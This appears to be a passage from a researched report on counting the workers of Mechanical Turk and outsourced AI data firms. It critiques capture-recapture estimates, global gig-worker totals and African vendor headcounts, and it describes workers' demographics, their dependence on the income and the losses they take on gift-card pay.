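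These figures can all be right because they count different things. Amazon's total counted registered workers, so it could include someone who opened an account in 2006, did one HIT and never came back. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports that Amazon was still advertising half a million workers in August 2017.

Silberman and Irani do not say whether the 50,000 active workers are people who worked in the past week, the past year or some other period. They had seen a gap between accounts and users on their review site, Turkopticon, which had 56,000 accounts in January 2016 but only about 1,000 people posting a review in an average month.

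Full-time equivalents measure the amount of labour, not the number of people. If a site's workers put in a total of 40,000 hours a week, that is 1,000 full-time equivalents at 40 hours each, whether 1,000 people work full-time or 10,000 people work four hours a week.

In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) estimated that one university laboratory could reach 7,300 workers in three months by posting its experiments on Mechanical Turk.

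### Capture-recapture

Stewart and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch and counts how many of those fish have marks. The researchers used workers' Mechanical Turk ID numbers as the marks.

Suppose 1,000 workers answer a survey in March, 1,000 answer another in May, and 50 people answer both. Of the May group, 5% had also answered in March. If the May group is typical of the whole site, the 1,000 people from March must be 5% of all workers, so there are 20,000:

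N = (first sample × second sample) ÷ overlap

N = (1,000 × 1,000) ÷ 50 = 20,000

The simple formula assumes that nobody leaves between the surveys. If a fifth of the workers leave after March and newcomers replace them, the expected overlap falls from 50 to 40, and the estimate rises to 25,000 even though the number of workers on the site hasn't changed.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to take part. Suppose the site has 20,000 workers, of whom 2,000 use it constantly and 18,000 use it occasionally, and each of two surveys gets 500 answers from each group. A constant user has a 25% chance of answering any one survey, so about 125 of them answer both (2,000 × 0.25 × 0.25). An occasional user has a chance of less than 3%, so only about 14 answer both. The overlap is 139 instead of the 50 expected if all workers were equally likely to answer, and the formula gives about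 7,200 workers, a little over a third of the true number.

### What seven laboratories found

Stewart and colleagues pooled records from seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, covering 114,460 completed sessions by 33,408 people from January 2012 to March 2015. They treated each quarter as a new sample and used a version of the capture-recapture method that allows for people joining and leaving.

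The average laboratory could reach an estimated 7,300 Mechanical Turk workers in a quarter, and all seven laboratories together could reach about 11,800. In just over three years, 33,408 people took part in their experiments, because 26% of the average laboratory's pool left each quarter and others replaced them. Half of the pool had left after about seven months. Some of these workers may have stayed on Mechanical Turk but stopped doing that laboratory's experiments.

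The pool of workers a laboratory drew on varied with the size of its batches of HITs, from an estimated 3,400 workers for the smallest to 11,400 for the largest. Higher pay did not widen the pool. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the most active workers took new HITs quickly and crowded others out.

Two unusually large surveys ran at the same time in spring 2015. One attracted 9,950 workers and the other 3,014, and 1,839 workers took both. Multiplying the two survey sizes and dividing by the overlap gives about 16,300 workers, in line with the published estimate of 16,306.

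All of these figures leave out large parts of the site's workforce. Most of the laboratories accepted almost only Americans with good approval rates, and the records don't include workers who labelled images but never took part in psychology experiments.

### Allowing for very active workers

Stewart and colleagues knew that some people took part unusually often. When they removed everyone who had appeared in at least ten of the 13 quarters, the estimate for the seven laboratories rose only from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues object that removing these people does not solve the problem, because the remaining workers still differ greatly in how active they are.

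Their own study used a 30-second survey that paid five cents. They posted it every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered, and in June 2,828 did, including 593 from April. The simple formula gives:

(2,812 × 2,828) ÷ 593 ≈ 13,410

The researchers got higher estimates of the number of workers when they compared months that were further apart, which suggested that workers were leaving. After allowing for departures, they estimated an average of about 12,000 workers, half of whom would leave within 404 days.

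Far too many people answered only once, and a smaller group answered far too often, for the responses to have come by chance from 12,000 equally active workers. With about 3,000 responses a month, each worker would have had a one-in-four chance of answering in any month, and a typical worker would have answered about seven times over 28 months.

Difallah and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that let the chance of answering vary from worker to worker. According to the best fit, 78% of workers would never have answered in the whole 28 months. The 39,461 people who did answer were the other 22%:

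39,461 ÷ 0.2207 ≈ 178,800

The researchers never observed most of the people in that total, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A more cautious method gave a minimum of 97,579, and another gave 125,000 to 130,000. The researchers settled on "at least 100K-200K workers".

The figures also cover different periods, since the 12,000 is for workers present at one time and the 178,800 includes everyone who was on the site at any point in 28 months. If half the workers left every 404 days and newcomers replaced them, 178,800 would mean roughly 72,000 at any one time. The conversion is rough because occasional workers may have come and gone faster than regular ones.

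Difallah and colleagues also say that about 2,450 workers were available "at any given time". They multiplied 178,800 by the average worker's chance of answering the survey within a month, about 1.4%. So 2,450 is their model's estimate of how many people would take the survey in a month, not how many were logged in at a particular moment.

They call the estimate of 7,300 incorrect, which is partly unfair. It probably was too low because some workers are more active than others, but Stewart and colleagues were estimating how many workers one laboratory could reach in one quarter, and they said the whole site had more.

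### A direct count

Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, used records from TurkPrime (now CloudResearch) to show that the site was large, without having to estimate how many workers they had missed. Researchers had used TurkPrime's software to run more than 100,000 studies since 2015. At least 250,810 workers had completed a HIT through it, more than 226,500 of them in the United States.

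From 2016 to 2018, between 80,000 and 85,000 Americans worked on Mechanical Turk each year, and more than half of them were new. In a single month, the number was 15,000 to 30,000. The busiest 5.7% of workers, about 4,800 people, did 42% of the tasks.

Researchers often required at least 100 completed HITs, which excluded about 35% of workers, and the busiest people took many of the remaining places in studies. This helps explain why a site with a quarter of a million workers could look so small to researchers. Robinson and colleagues had a commercial reason to show that the pool was not exhausted, since their company helped customers recruit from it. Their count is still good evidence of the minimum size, although it counts accounts, and some people may have had more than one.

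| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | Registered workers, according to Amazon | Advertised from 2011 or earlier until at least 2017 |
| 250,810 | Workers who completed a HIT through TurkPrime | 2015 to 2019 |
| 178,800 | Estimated total on the site at any point | 28 months, 2015 to 2017 |
| 80,000 to 85,000 | Americans who completed a HIT through TurkPrime | One year |
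| 15,000 to 30,000 | The same | One month |
| 7,300 | Workers within reach of an average laboratory | One quarter |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Full-time equivalents | Estimate from 2013 |

A reasonable estimate for the late 2010s is that a few tens of thousands of people worked on Mechanical Turk in a given month, and well over 100,000 over a year or two. No comparable figures exist for the site's last years. These figures also don't show how many people did data work for AI, because the researchers counted people who took surveys and experiments.

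### Online workers around the world

Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, tried to count workers on every platform where people deliver the work and receive their pay online. They found 351 such platforms. The 162 platforms for which they could find figures had 140 million registered profiles. They used web traffic and search data to predict another 23 million on the rest, for a total of 163 million.

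Far fewer people had earned anything than had registered. On the seven platforms with public figures, an average of 8.6% of registered users had completed a job, which implies 14 million people worldwide. On six platforms, an average of 2% had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000, which implies 3.3 million. Kässi and colleagues estimated 19 million and 5 million in an earlier draft, which is still online.

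The researchers made two corrections to estimate the number of workers from the number of profiles. In surveys, workers were active on an average of 1.83 platforms, so the same person could be counted more than once. But 21% said they shared an account or passed work to others, so the researchers assumed one extra worker for each of these respondents.

| | Ever paid | At least ten projects or $1,000 |
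|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 14 million | 3.3 million |
| Divided by 1.83 for people on several platforms | 7.7 million | 1.8 million |
| Multiplied by 1.21 for shared accounts | 9.3 million | 2.2 million |

The weakest step in the estimate by Kässi and colleagues is the 8.6% share of profiles whose owners had ever worked. That share ranged from 0.2% to 36.8% across the seven platforms, with a median of only 1.3%. Applied to 163 million profiles, the median would give about 2 million people who had ever worked, before any corrections. Kässi and colleagues put the upper limit at 75 million. Their figure of 14 million is therefore a guess at the order of magnitude.

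The higher threshold is also easy to meet with small tasks. If a HIT counts as a project, someone who has done ten five-cent HITs has met it after earning 50 cents.

*Working Without Borders*, a later World Bank report by Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023), gives much higher numbers, estimating that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. The lower figure is for registered workers, with duplicates removed, and is based on platforms' websites and traffic. It is close to the 163 million profiles that Kässi and colleagues counted, but the two totals do not confirm each other, because the World Bank figure leaves out China and two Chinese platforms supplied 46 million of those profiles.

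The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 countries. It includes 132.5 million "main" gig workers, and the other 70% did gig work as a secondary or marginal activity. Not all main workers were full-time, because under the World Bank's definition someone who did 20 hours of gig work a week could count as one while earning only a little over a quarter of their income from it.

The estimate that 132.5 million people depend on online gig work is hard to reconcile with the estimate that only about 9 million had ever been paid for it. The World Bank searched more thoroughly for regional platforms and reached people who do not speak English, which would explain some of the difference. But Kässi and colleagues warn that surveys often mix remote work with local gigs, online selling and house rentals, so some respondents may have had other kinds of income in mind.

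Some of the apparent growth in the number of workers since 2013 comes from counting more platforms. According to the World Bank, an earlier study estimated that there were 48 million workers in 2013, using figures from five leading platforms.

None of these totals counts AI data work separately. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, notes that the World Bank's category covers both freelancing and micro-tasking. The total includes people who design logos as well as people who label tomatoes in photographs of salads. Even a count of micro-taskers alone would include people who only answer market-research surveys.

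### Why employees are harder to find

Outsiders rarely see a vendor's payroll, and it may not show who does data work. This makes a vendor's data workers hard to count, although having a payroll should make them easier to count than workers on Mechanical Turk.

Outsiders can only estimate how many people do AI data work at TaskUs, for example, from the company's revenue. AI services bring in 18% of that revenue. If they also employed 18% of the staff, about 11,800 people would work in AI services, but this assumes that a data worker brings in as much money as a customer-support agent.

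Confidentiality clauses also keep vendors from disclosing worker numbers, but Casilli says in Rest of World's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* that people at big companies sometimes do not know how many workers they have.

Job titles such as "customer service representative" also hide data workers, and some firms describe everything they do as "call centre services", according to Pidoux and colleagues. An employee who labels images one day in five could count as one data worker, a fifth of a worker or none.

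Short contracts and subcontracting also make workers harder to count. A vendor with 1,000 desks that replaces everyone every six months has a headcount of 1,000 but employs 2,000 people in a year. If it passes work to a subcontractor, both companies may count the same people in the figures they publicize.

Pidoux and colleagues know of no official database or statistics on data workers in Africa. Madagascar's digital ministry has published figures for outsourcing, which CapMad's *Madagascar* reports as about 230 companies and more than 15,000 jobs. Of the employees, 51%, or roughly 7,700 people, work with "computer data". That category could include typing invoices into a spreadsheet as well as labelling street scenes for a carmaker, so some of these people may not do AI work.

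Even the total is uncertain. Foundever (2025), an outsourcing company that promotes Madagascar to clients, estimates that the same industry has 30,000 jobs. The industry may have grown between the two estimates, or the company may have used a broader definition.

Labour force surveys would miss many platform workers even if they had a better category for them. Kässi and colleagues point out that platform work is often a side income, that people may not report small earnings to the tax office, and that platforms usually don't have to report them either.

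### The headcounts on the African map

Pidoux and colleagues' map of outsourced data work in Africa includes 17 firms and 43 countries. Union members named companies they knew from experience, and the team collected details from the companies' websites.

Staff numbers were found for ten of the firms. The largest were 3,047,956 employees for AfricaShore, 410,000 for "Teleperformance Nigeria", 82,000 for "Majorel Kenya" and 25,000 for Sigma AI. These can't be numbers of African data workers, because three million employees would make AfricaShore larger than almost any company in the world.

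Two of the figures are worldwide totals for whole companies. Majorel's *Annual Report 2022* gives more than 82,000 team members in 45 countries, most of them outside Kenya. Teleperformance (2023) reported more than 410,000 employees in 91 countries. Both companies' main business is customer service, so most of these people probably do no data work. Teleperformance has since bought Majorel, so adding the two figures to a current total for Teleperformance would count many people twice.

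AfricaShore's figure of 3,047,956 is most likely an earlier size of its network, which would include people who had sent in a CV but never worked for the company. In a business directory, AfricaShore describes itself as an outsourcing platform with "a network of 4 million professionals", including more than 360,000 freelance IT consultants. In an advertisement on Emploi.ci's *Emplois Software Engineer Côte d´ivoire*, it asks software testers for CVs to pass on to clients "for their future recruitment campaigns".

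Sigma AI relies on remote workers and has no local offices in Africa, according to Pidoux and colleagues. Its figure of 25,000 may refer to people who have registered to work from anywhere in the world.

The six remaining firms are much smaller. Hugo has 3,800 employees, StepWise has between 1,001 and 5,000, and the other four have fewer than 200 each. Together they employ roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people, some of whom will be managers or call-centre staff. The list has no figure for Sama, where most respondents to the team's questionnaire had worked.

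Pidoux and colleagues conclude from the headcounts that large multinationals dominate the industry. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from these numbers, because a company with many employees worldwide may do little data work in Africa.

The figure of 43 countries is also uncertain. AfricaShore alone claims a presence in 37 African countries, so it could account for most of them. If a "presence" can mean a list of available consultants, some of those countries may have no data-work office.

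The project page for an earlier version of the map, *DATA4MODS*, lists 78 outsourcing centres in 39 countries, including eight in Nigeria. Centres are easier to check than headcounts, but counting them does not show how many people work there. The 78 centres would employ 7,800 people at 100 each, or 78,000 at 1,000 each. Neither figure would include remote workers, whose numbers can change suddenly. In March 2024, Remotasks reportedly stopped operating in several countries without explanation, and workers in Kenya and Nigeria lost access.

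The map is still useful for finding out which companies to ask and where to look for their offices, but not for estimating the number of data workers in Africa.

### What a usable count would need

A count needs a definition that fits both Mechanical Turk and outsourced workers, such as anyone paid for at least one hour of data work in the past month. Separate figures for total hours and for people who worked more than 20 hours a week would avoid treating occasional labellers as full-time workers.

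Platforms could supply most of the data needed from them using existing records, which show which accounts they paid, for which tasks and in which country. A random sample of account holders could then be asked how many other platforms they use and whether anyone helps them. Kässi and colleagues call for representative surveys of this kind because their own corrections came from small samples in a few countries.

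Vendors would need to report the number of people and hours on data projects at each site, whatever the job titles. If only the company that pays a worker's wages reports her, subcontracting won't cause anyone to be counted twice. Clients could report how many hours of work they bought, which would show whether vendors had left anyone out. Even clients that pay per image usually need an estimate of the time the work takes to judge a vendor's price.

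Statistical offices could add a question about data work to their labour force surveys. The question should cover second jobs and a period of at least a month, since one about only the past week would probably miss someone who labels images two evenings a month.

Researchers can estimate the number of workers in one country without the companies' help by using capture-recapture, as others have done for microworkers in France. They would need to recruit through several platforms and task types and account for very active workers. Redundancy notices like those at Sama and Telus provide some of the most reliable numbers for vendors, but only when the workers are about to lose their jobs.

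## Who the workers are

Around 2016, about three-quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers lived in the United States, and they were younger and better educated than the average American worker. Data-work firms in Madagascar and Egypt also hire young graduates. Researchers surveyed thousands of Mechanical Turk workers but know outsourcing staff mainly from interviews, site visits and small questionnaires, so the comparison is uneven.

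### Why most Mechanical Turk workers were American

At first, Amazon paid cash only to workers with an American bank account and gave everyone else Amazon gift cards. This discouraged people abroad, and typically 70–80% of workers were American. Then Amazon began paying Indian workers in rupees. Ipeirotis's *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* reports a survey of 1,000 workers from February 2010, soon after the change, in which 46.8% lived in the United States and 34% in India.

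India's share later fell, although Amazon still paid Indians in cash. Amazon's 2012 restriction on new accounts from abroad likely caused the decline. According to *Income security in the on-demand economy* (Berg, 2016), Amazon said that foreigners could now join by invitation, but workers on forums believed it had simply shut them out, probably because of losses from fraud. The paper reports the ILO's first survey of crowdworkers, from November and December 2015, when 71% of the Indian respondents had been on Mechanical Turk for more than three years.

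Difallah and colleagues surveyed workers repeatedly from March 2015 to July 2017 and found that 75% were in the United States, 16% in India and 1.1% in Canada, which came third. They thought the Indian figure was too high, because the odds of taking part were 46% higher for Indians than for others. Dividing 16% by 1.46 to correct for this gives 11%, which would raise the American share to about 79%. The American share dropped sharply in May 2016, apparently because Amazon had reopened registration to foreigners, but then drifted back towards its earlier level.

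Some requesters also accepted only workers in the United States. In one week of December 2015, 19% of all batches of HITs, and 39% of those from academics, had this restriction, according to Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016). Kauffman (2021), in *What I Have Learned From International Turkers*, gives several reasons. Some studies were about Americans, and some grants limited where researchers could spend the money. Other requesters only needed English speakers, but limited their HITs to Americans because they did not understand Amazon's qualification system or could not afford to use it.

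A worker in Nairobi had fewer tasks to choose from than a worker in Ohio and was paid in gift cards, so she had less reason to stay.

### Age, sex and education

These surveys describe the site roughly ten years before it closed:

| | Difallah and colleagues | Pew Research Center | Berg, United States | Berg, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2015 to July 2017 | February 2016 | Late 2015 | Late 2015 |
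| Respondents | 39,461, all countries | 3,370, United States | 686 | 128 |
| Women | 51% (55% of Americans) | About half | 48% | 31% |
| Age | 60% born after 1980 | 88% under 50 | Average 35.5 | Average 31.9 |
| College degree | Not asked | 51% | 45% | 91% |
| Income from the site | Not asked | All or most of income for 25% | Main source for 38% | Main source for 49% |

Among employed American adults, 36% had a degree and 66% were under 50, so Mechanical Turk workers stood out in both education and age. Ipeirotis had also found a high proportion of men among workers in India in 2010. He suggested that more Indians treated the site as a proper source of income, while many Americans were parents at home or people without enough work who were supplementing their household's income.

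American workers also had lower household incomes, with a median of about $47,000 compared with $57,000 nationally, in data that Difallah and colleagues collected. CloudResearch later reported that American workers on the site matched the US population in income, sex and race and differed only in being younger. CloudResearch had a commercial reason to stress the similarities because its customers wanted representative samples.

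### Did they only want pocket money?

People who defend low pay for casual work often say the work provides extra cash for those who don't really need it. Berg traces this argument to American temp agencies. In 1958 an executive at one of them, Kelly Girl, described a typical temp as a bored housewife who might work until she had paid for a new fur coat. But a study from the early 1960s found that three-quarters of female temps worked mainly to earn money, and that more than twice as many needed the money for daily living expenses as for extras.

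In Pew Research Center's 2016 survey, 53% of Mechanical Turk workers said the site provided "very little" of their income. In the ILO survey, 60% had another paid job, and 40% of those people did HITs during that job's working hours. One said this was "like getting paid a little extra at my other job".

Even a small second income can pay for necessities. When the ILO asked crowdworkers for their main reason for doing the work, 45% of the Americans said they wanted to add to their pay from other jobs, and only about 6% chose enjoyment or leisure. Many were short of work, since 61% wanted more work of some other kind.

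The ILO found that 38% of American workers depended on the site, while Pew found 25%. The ILO's figure is probably higher partly because it surveyed only people who had completed at least 500 HITs, which excluded those who had tried the site and given up. The questions also differed. If a worker got 40% of her income from Mechanical Turk and 30% from each of two other jobs, the site was her main source of income but did not provide most of it.

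Americans who relied mainly on crowdwork were much less financially secure than other American crowdworkers. Berg found that 59% of them did not have enough savings for a $500 emergency, compared with 26% of the others. They were also more likely to have no health insurance (38% against 17%), and only 9% were paying into social security, the state scheme for pensions and disability, compared with 77% of the others.

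They also did more of the work than their numbers suggest. Across Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, the other platform in the survey, 37% of respondents relied mainly on crowdwork and averaged 36.5 hours a week, while the rest averaged 23.5 hours. The dependent workers' share of all the hours was therefore:

(0.37 × 36.5) ÷ (0.37 × 36.5 + 0.63 × 23.5) = 48%

So even if most workers wanted only a supplement, people who needed the income did nearly half of the work in this sample.

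Some workers could not easily have worked elsewhere. Among the Americans, 16% of women and 5% of men said their main reason for doing crowdwork was that they could only work from home. Twelve per cent had a long-term illness or disability that affected the kind of paid work they could do. Kauffman, too, could only work from home because of illness.

### Graduates in outsourcing firms

The Malagasy firms that Tubaro and colleagues studied had small but highly qualified workforces that included recent graduates, mostly men, who often spoke French well. The clients are mainly French companies and only 26% of people in Madagascar speak French, so the language requirement probably favours people with more education. The graduates hoped that experience with data tasks would help them find better jobs. The low pay put off people with families to support, because Antananarivo was becoming more expensive.

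Egyptian firms also hired university graduates. At some, the staff were mostly young unmarried women who stayed for two or three years before starting a family or moving away. Managers gave this description in interviews, and they may not know all the reasons women leave. The team gives no percentages for the staff of either country's firms, so it is unclear whether graduates are more common there than on Mechanical Turk.

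Many graduates who tag photographs for a living have few good alternatives, as in Venezuela, where local wages lost their value. In the ILO survey, 18% of Indian workers on Mechanical Turk said their main reason for doing the work was that it paid better than other available jobs, compared with 1% of Americans.

Data workers elsewhere often have less education. Of the 34 people Rahman and Sultana interviewed in Bangladesh, only 8 had a degree, and 9 had attended only primary school. Twenty-eight were men, and the median age was 27. They were freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, not employees of outsourcing firms. In communities with low incomes and little schooling, people regarded platform work as a prestigious technology job.

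### How recruitment changes the picture

A survey posted as a task reaches the most active workers first. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 workers log in every day and the other 900 log in on one random day each month. A survey open for one day can reach all 100 daily users but only about 30 of the others. Daily users then make up 77% of the people who could answer, although they are 10% of the workforce. Leaving the survey open longer reduces the distortion.

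Pew Research Center surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for just over two weeks and warns that the volunteers who answered do not represent all workers. In its sample, 63% said they worked on the site every day, but the share among all workers is probably lower.

The share of respondents who were American also varied with the time of day, averaging about 45% at 10:00 UTC, when it was night in most of the United States, and about 90% at midnight UTC. Difallah and colleagues avoided this problem by posting their survey around the clock.

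The ILO also required survey participants to have an approval rate of at least 95%. This excluded workers whose rate had fallen below that after a mass rejection, so the survey probably missed some of the people whom requesters had treated worst.

None of these surveys focused on people who did data work for AI. In the week that Pew Research Center studied, surveys made up 13% of the batches on Mechanical Turk, while 37% involved reading information from pictures, often of sales receipts. The surveys may therefore have missed workers who transcribed receipts all day and never opened a questionnaire.

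Studies of outsourcing firms have different biases, depending on how researchers reached workers. Most of the workers Pidoux and colleagues reached through a union's network were out of work, so they may have had more complaints than current staff and felt freer to voice them. Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama with its managers' cooperation. A company that lets researchers in can influence which teams they see, and staff may be careful about what they say at work. Fairwork, which Sama later kept out of its sites, relied partly on unions to find workers. Comparing what workers say in each setting is more useful than treating any one setting as neutral.

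### What workers found when they did the research

Some data workers have studied the industry themselves and published their research through the Data Workers' Inquiry. In *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, Chávez (2024) interviewed one worker each from Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya. Amazon was paying them, or had paid them, in gift-card credit. Chávez, who lives in Venezuela, had received all his own earnings that way for nearly ten years.

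Workers have to find ways to exchange this credit for money to cover their basic needs. Chávez reports that they lose a significant percentage of their pay in the process, and that the effort involved makes it almost a second job. For example, a worker who earns $2.00 an hour in credit and sells it at a 20% discount is left with $1.60, before counting the time she spent finding a buyer.

The ILO survey could not have detected this loss. It excluded Mechanical Turk workers from outside the United States and India because Amazon did not pay them in cash. Even a survey that included them would have missed the loss if it had measured only their earnings in dollars.

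Kauffman describes a foreign worker who got 70% of their work from a single requester, a dependence that an average would also hide. Americans on the forums sometimes argued that pay would rise if foreigners refused the worst-paid tasks, but this worker could have lost most of their Mechanical Turk income by refusing.

Kauffman also writes about social media groups where people buy and sell American accounts. If someone abroad uses one, researchers may count that person as American. Difallah and colleagues checked respondents' locations electronically, but some workers use software to disguise theirs. Kauffman had never met anyone who had bought an account, so the article cannot show how much this trade affected the country figures.

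Seven interviews are too few to establish how much workers typically lose on gift cards, or whether Kenyans lose more than Brazilians. Chávez also belongs to the campaign group Turkopticon. The interviews are most useful for deciding what to ask in a larger survey, such as how much money workers have left after converting their pay.

### Do outsourced jobs lead to better ones?

The best evidence that outsourced data work helps people is a randomised trial at Sama in which average earnings showed a 40% gain. That gain may include wages from Sama itself, so it does not show that people found better jobs afterwards.

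Some annotators do become quality analysts, but such promotions are necessarily scarce, since one analyst can check the work of several annotators.

The evidence on people who leave is weaker. The high unemployment in the African questionnaire may reflect the union's contacts with people who had lost their jobs in disputes. The worker who told BehanBox about moving from Sama to CloudFactory ended up with lower pay, but that is one case. In Bangladesh, 7 of the 34 people whom Rahman and Sultana interviewed were trainers, so some freelancers can move into teaching. But the researchers recruited partly through training centres, where they were bound to meet trainers and unlikely to meet people who had given up.

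Secrecy makes it harder for workers to use their experience to find other jobs. Rahman and Sultana found that clients and platforms made freelancers sign confidentiality agreements and stopped them from showing finished work in their portfolios. An annotator at an outsourcing firm may face a similar problem if she can't name the client or describe the project in a job interview. Sama's annotators faced another obstacle because the company banned clients from approaching them with job offers.

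There is much better evidence that outsourced data work raises people's income than that it leads to a career. A proper test of the career claim, which no one has yet done, would follow all of a vendor's former workers for several years and compare them with similar applicants it did not hire. Sama had far more applicants than jobs, so there would have been plenty of people to compare.
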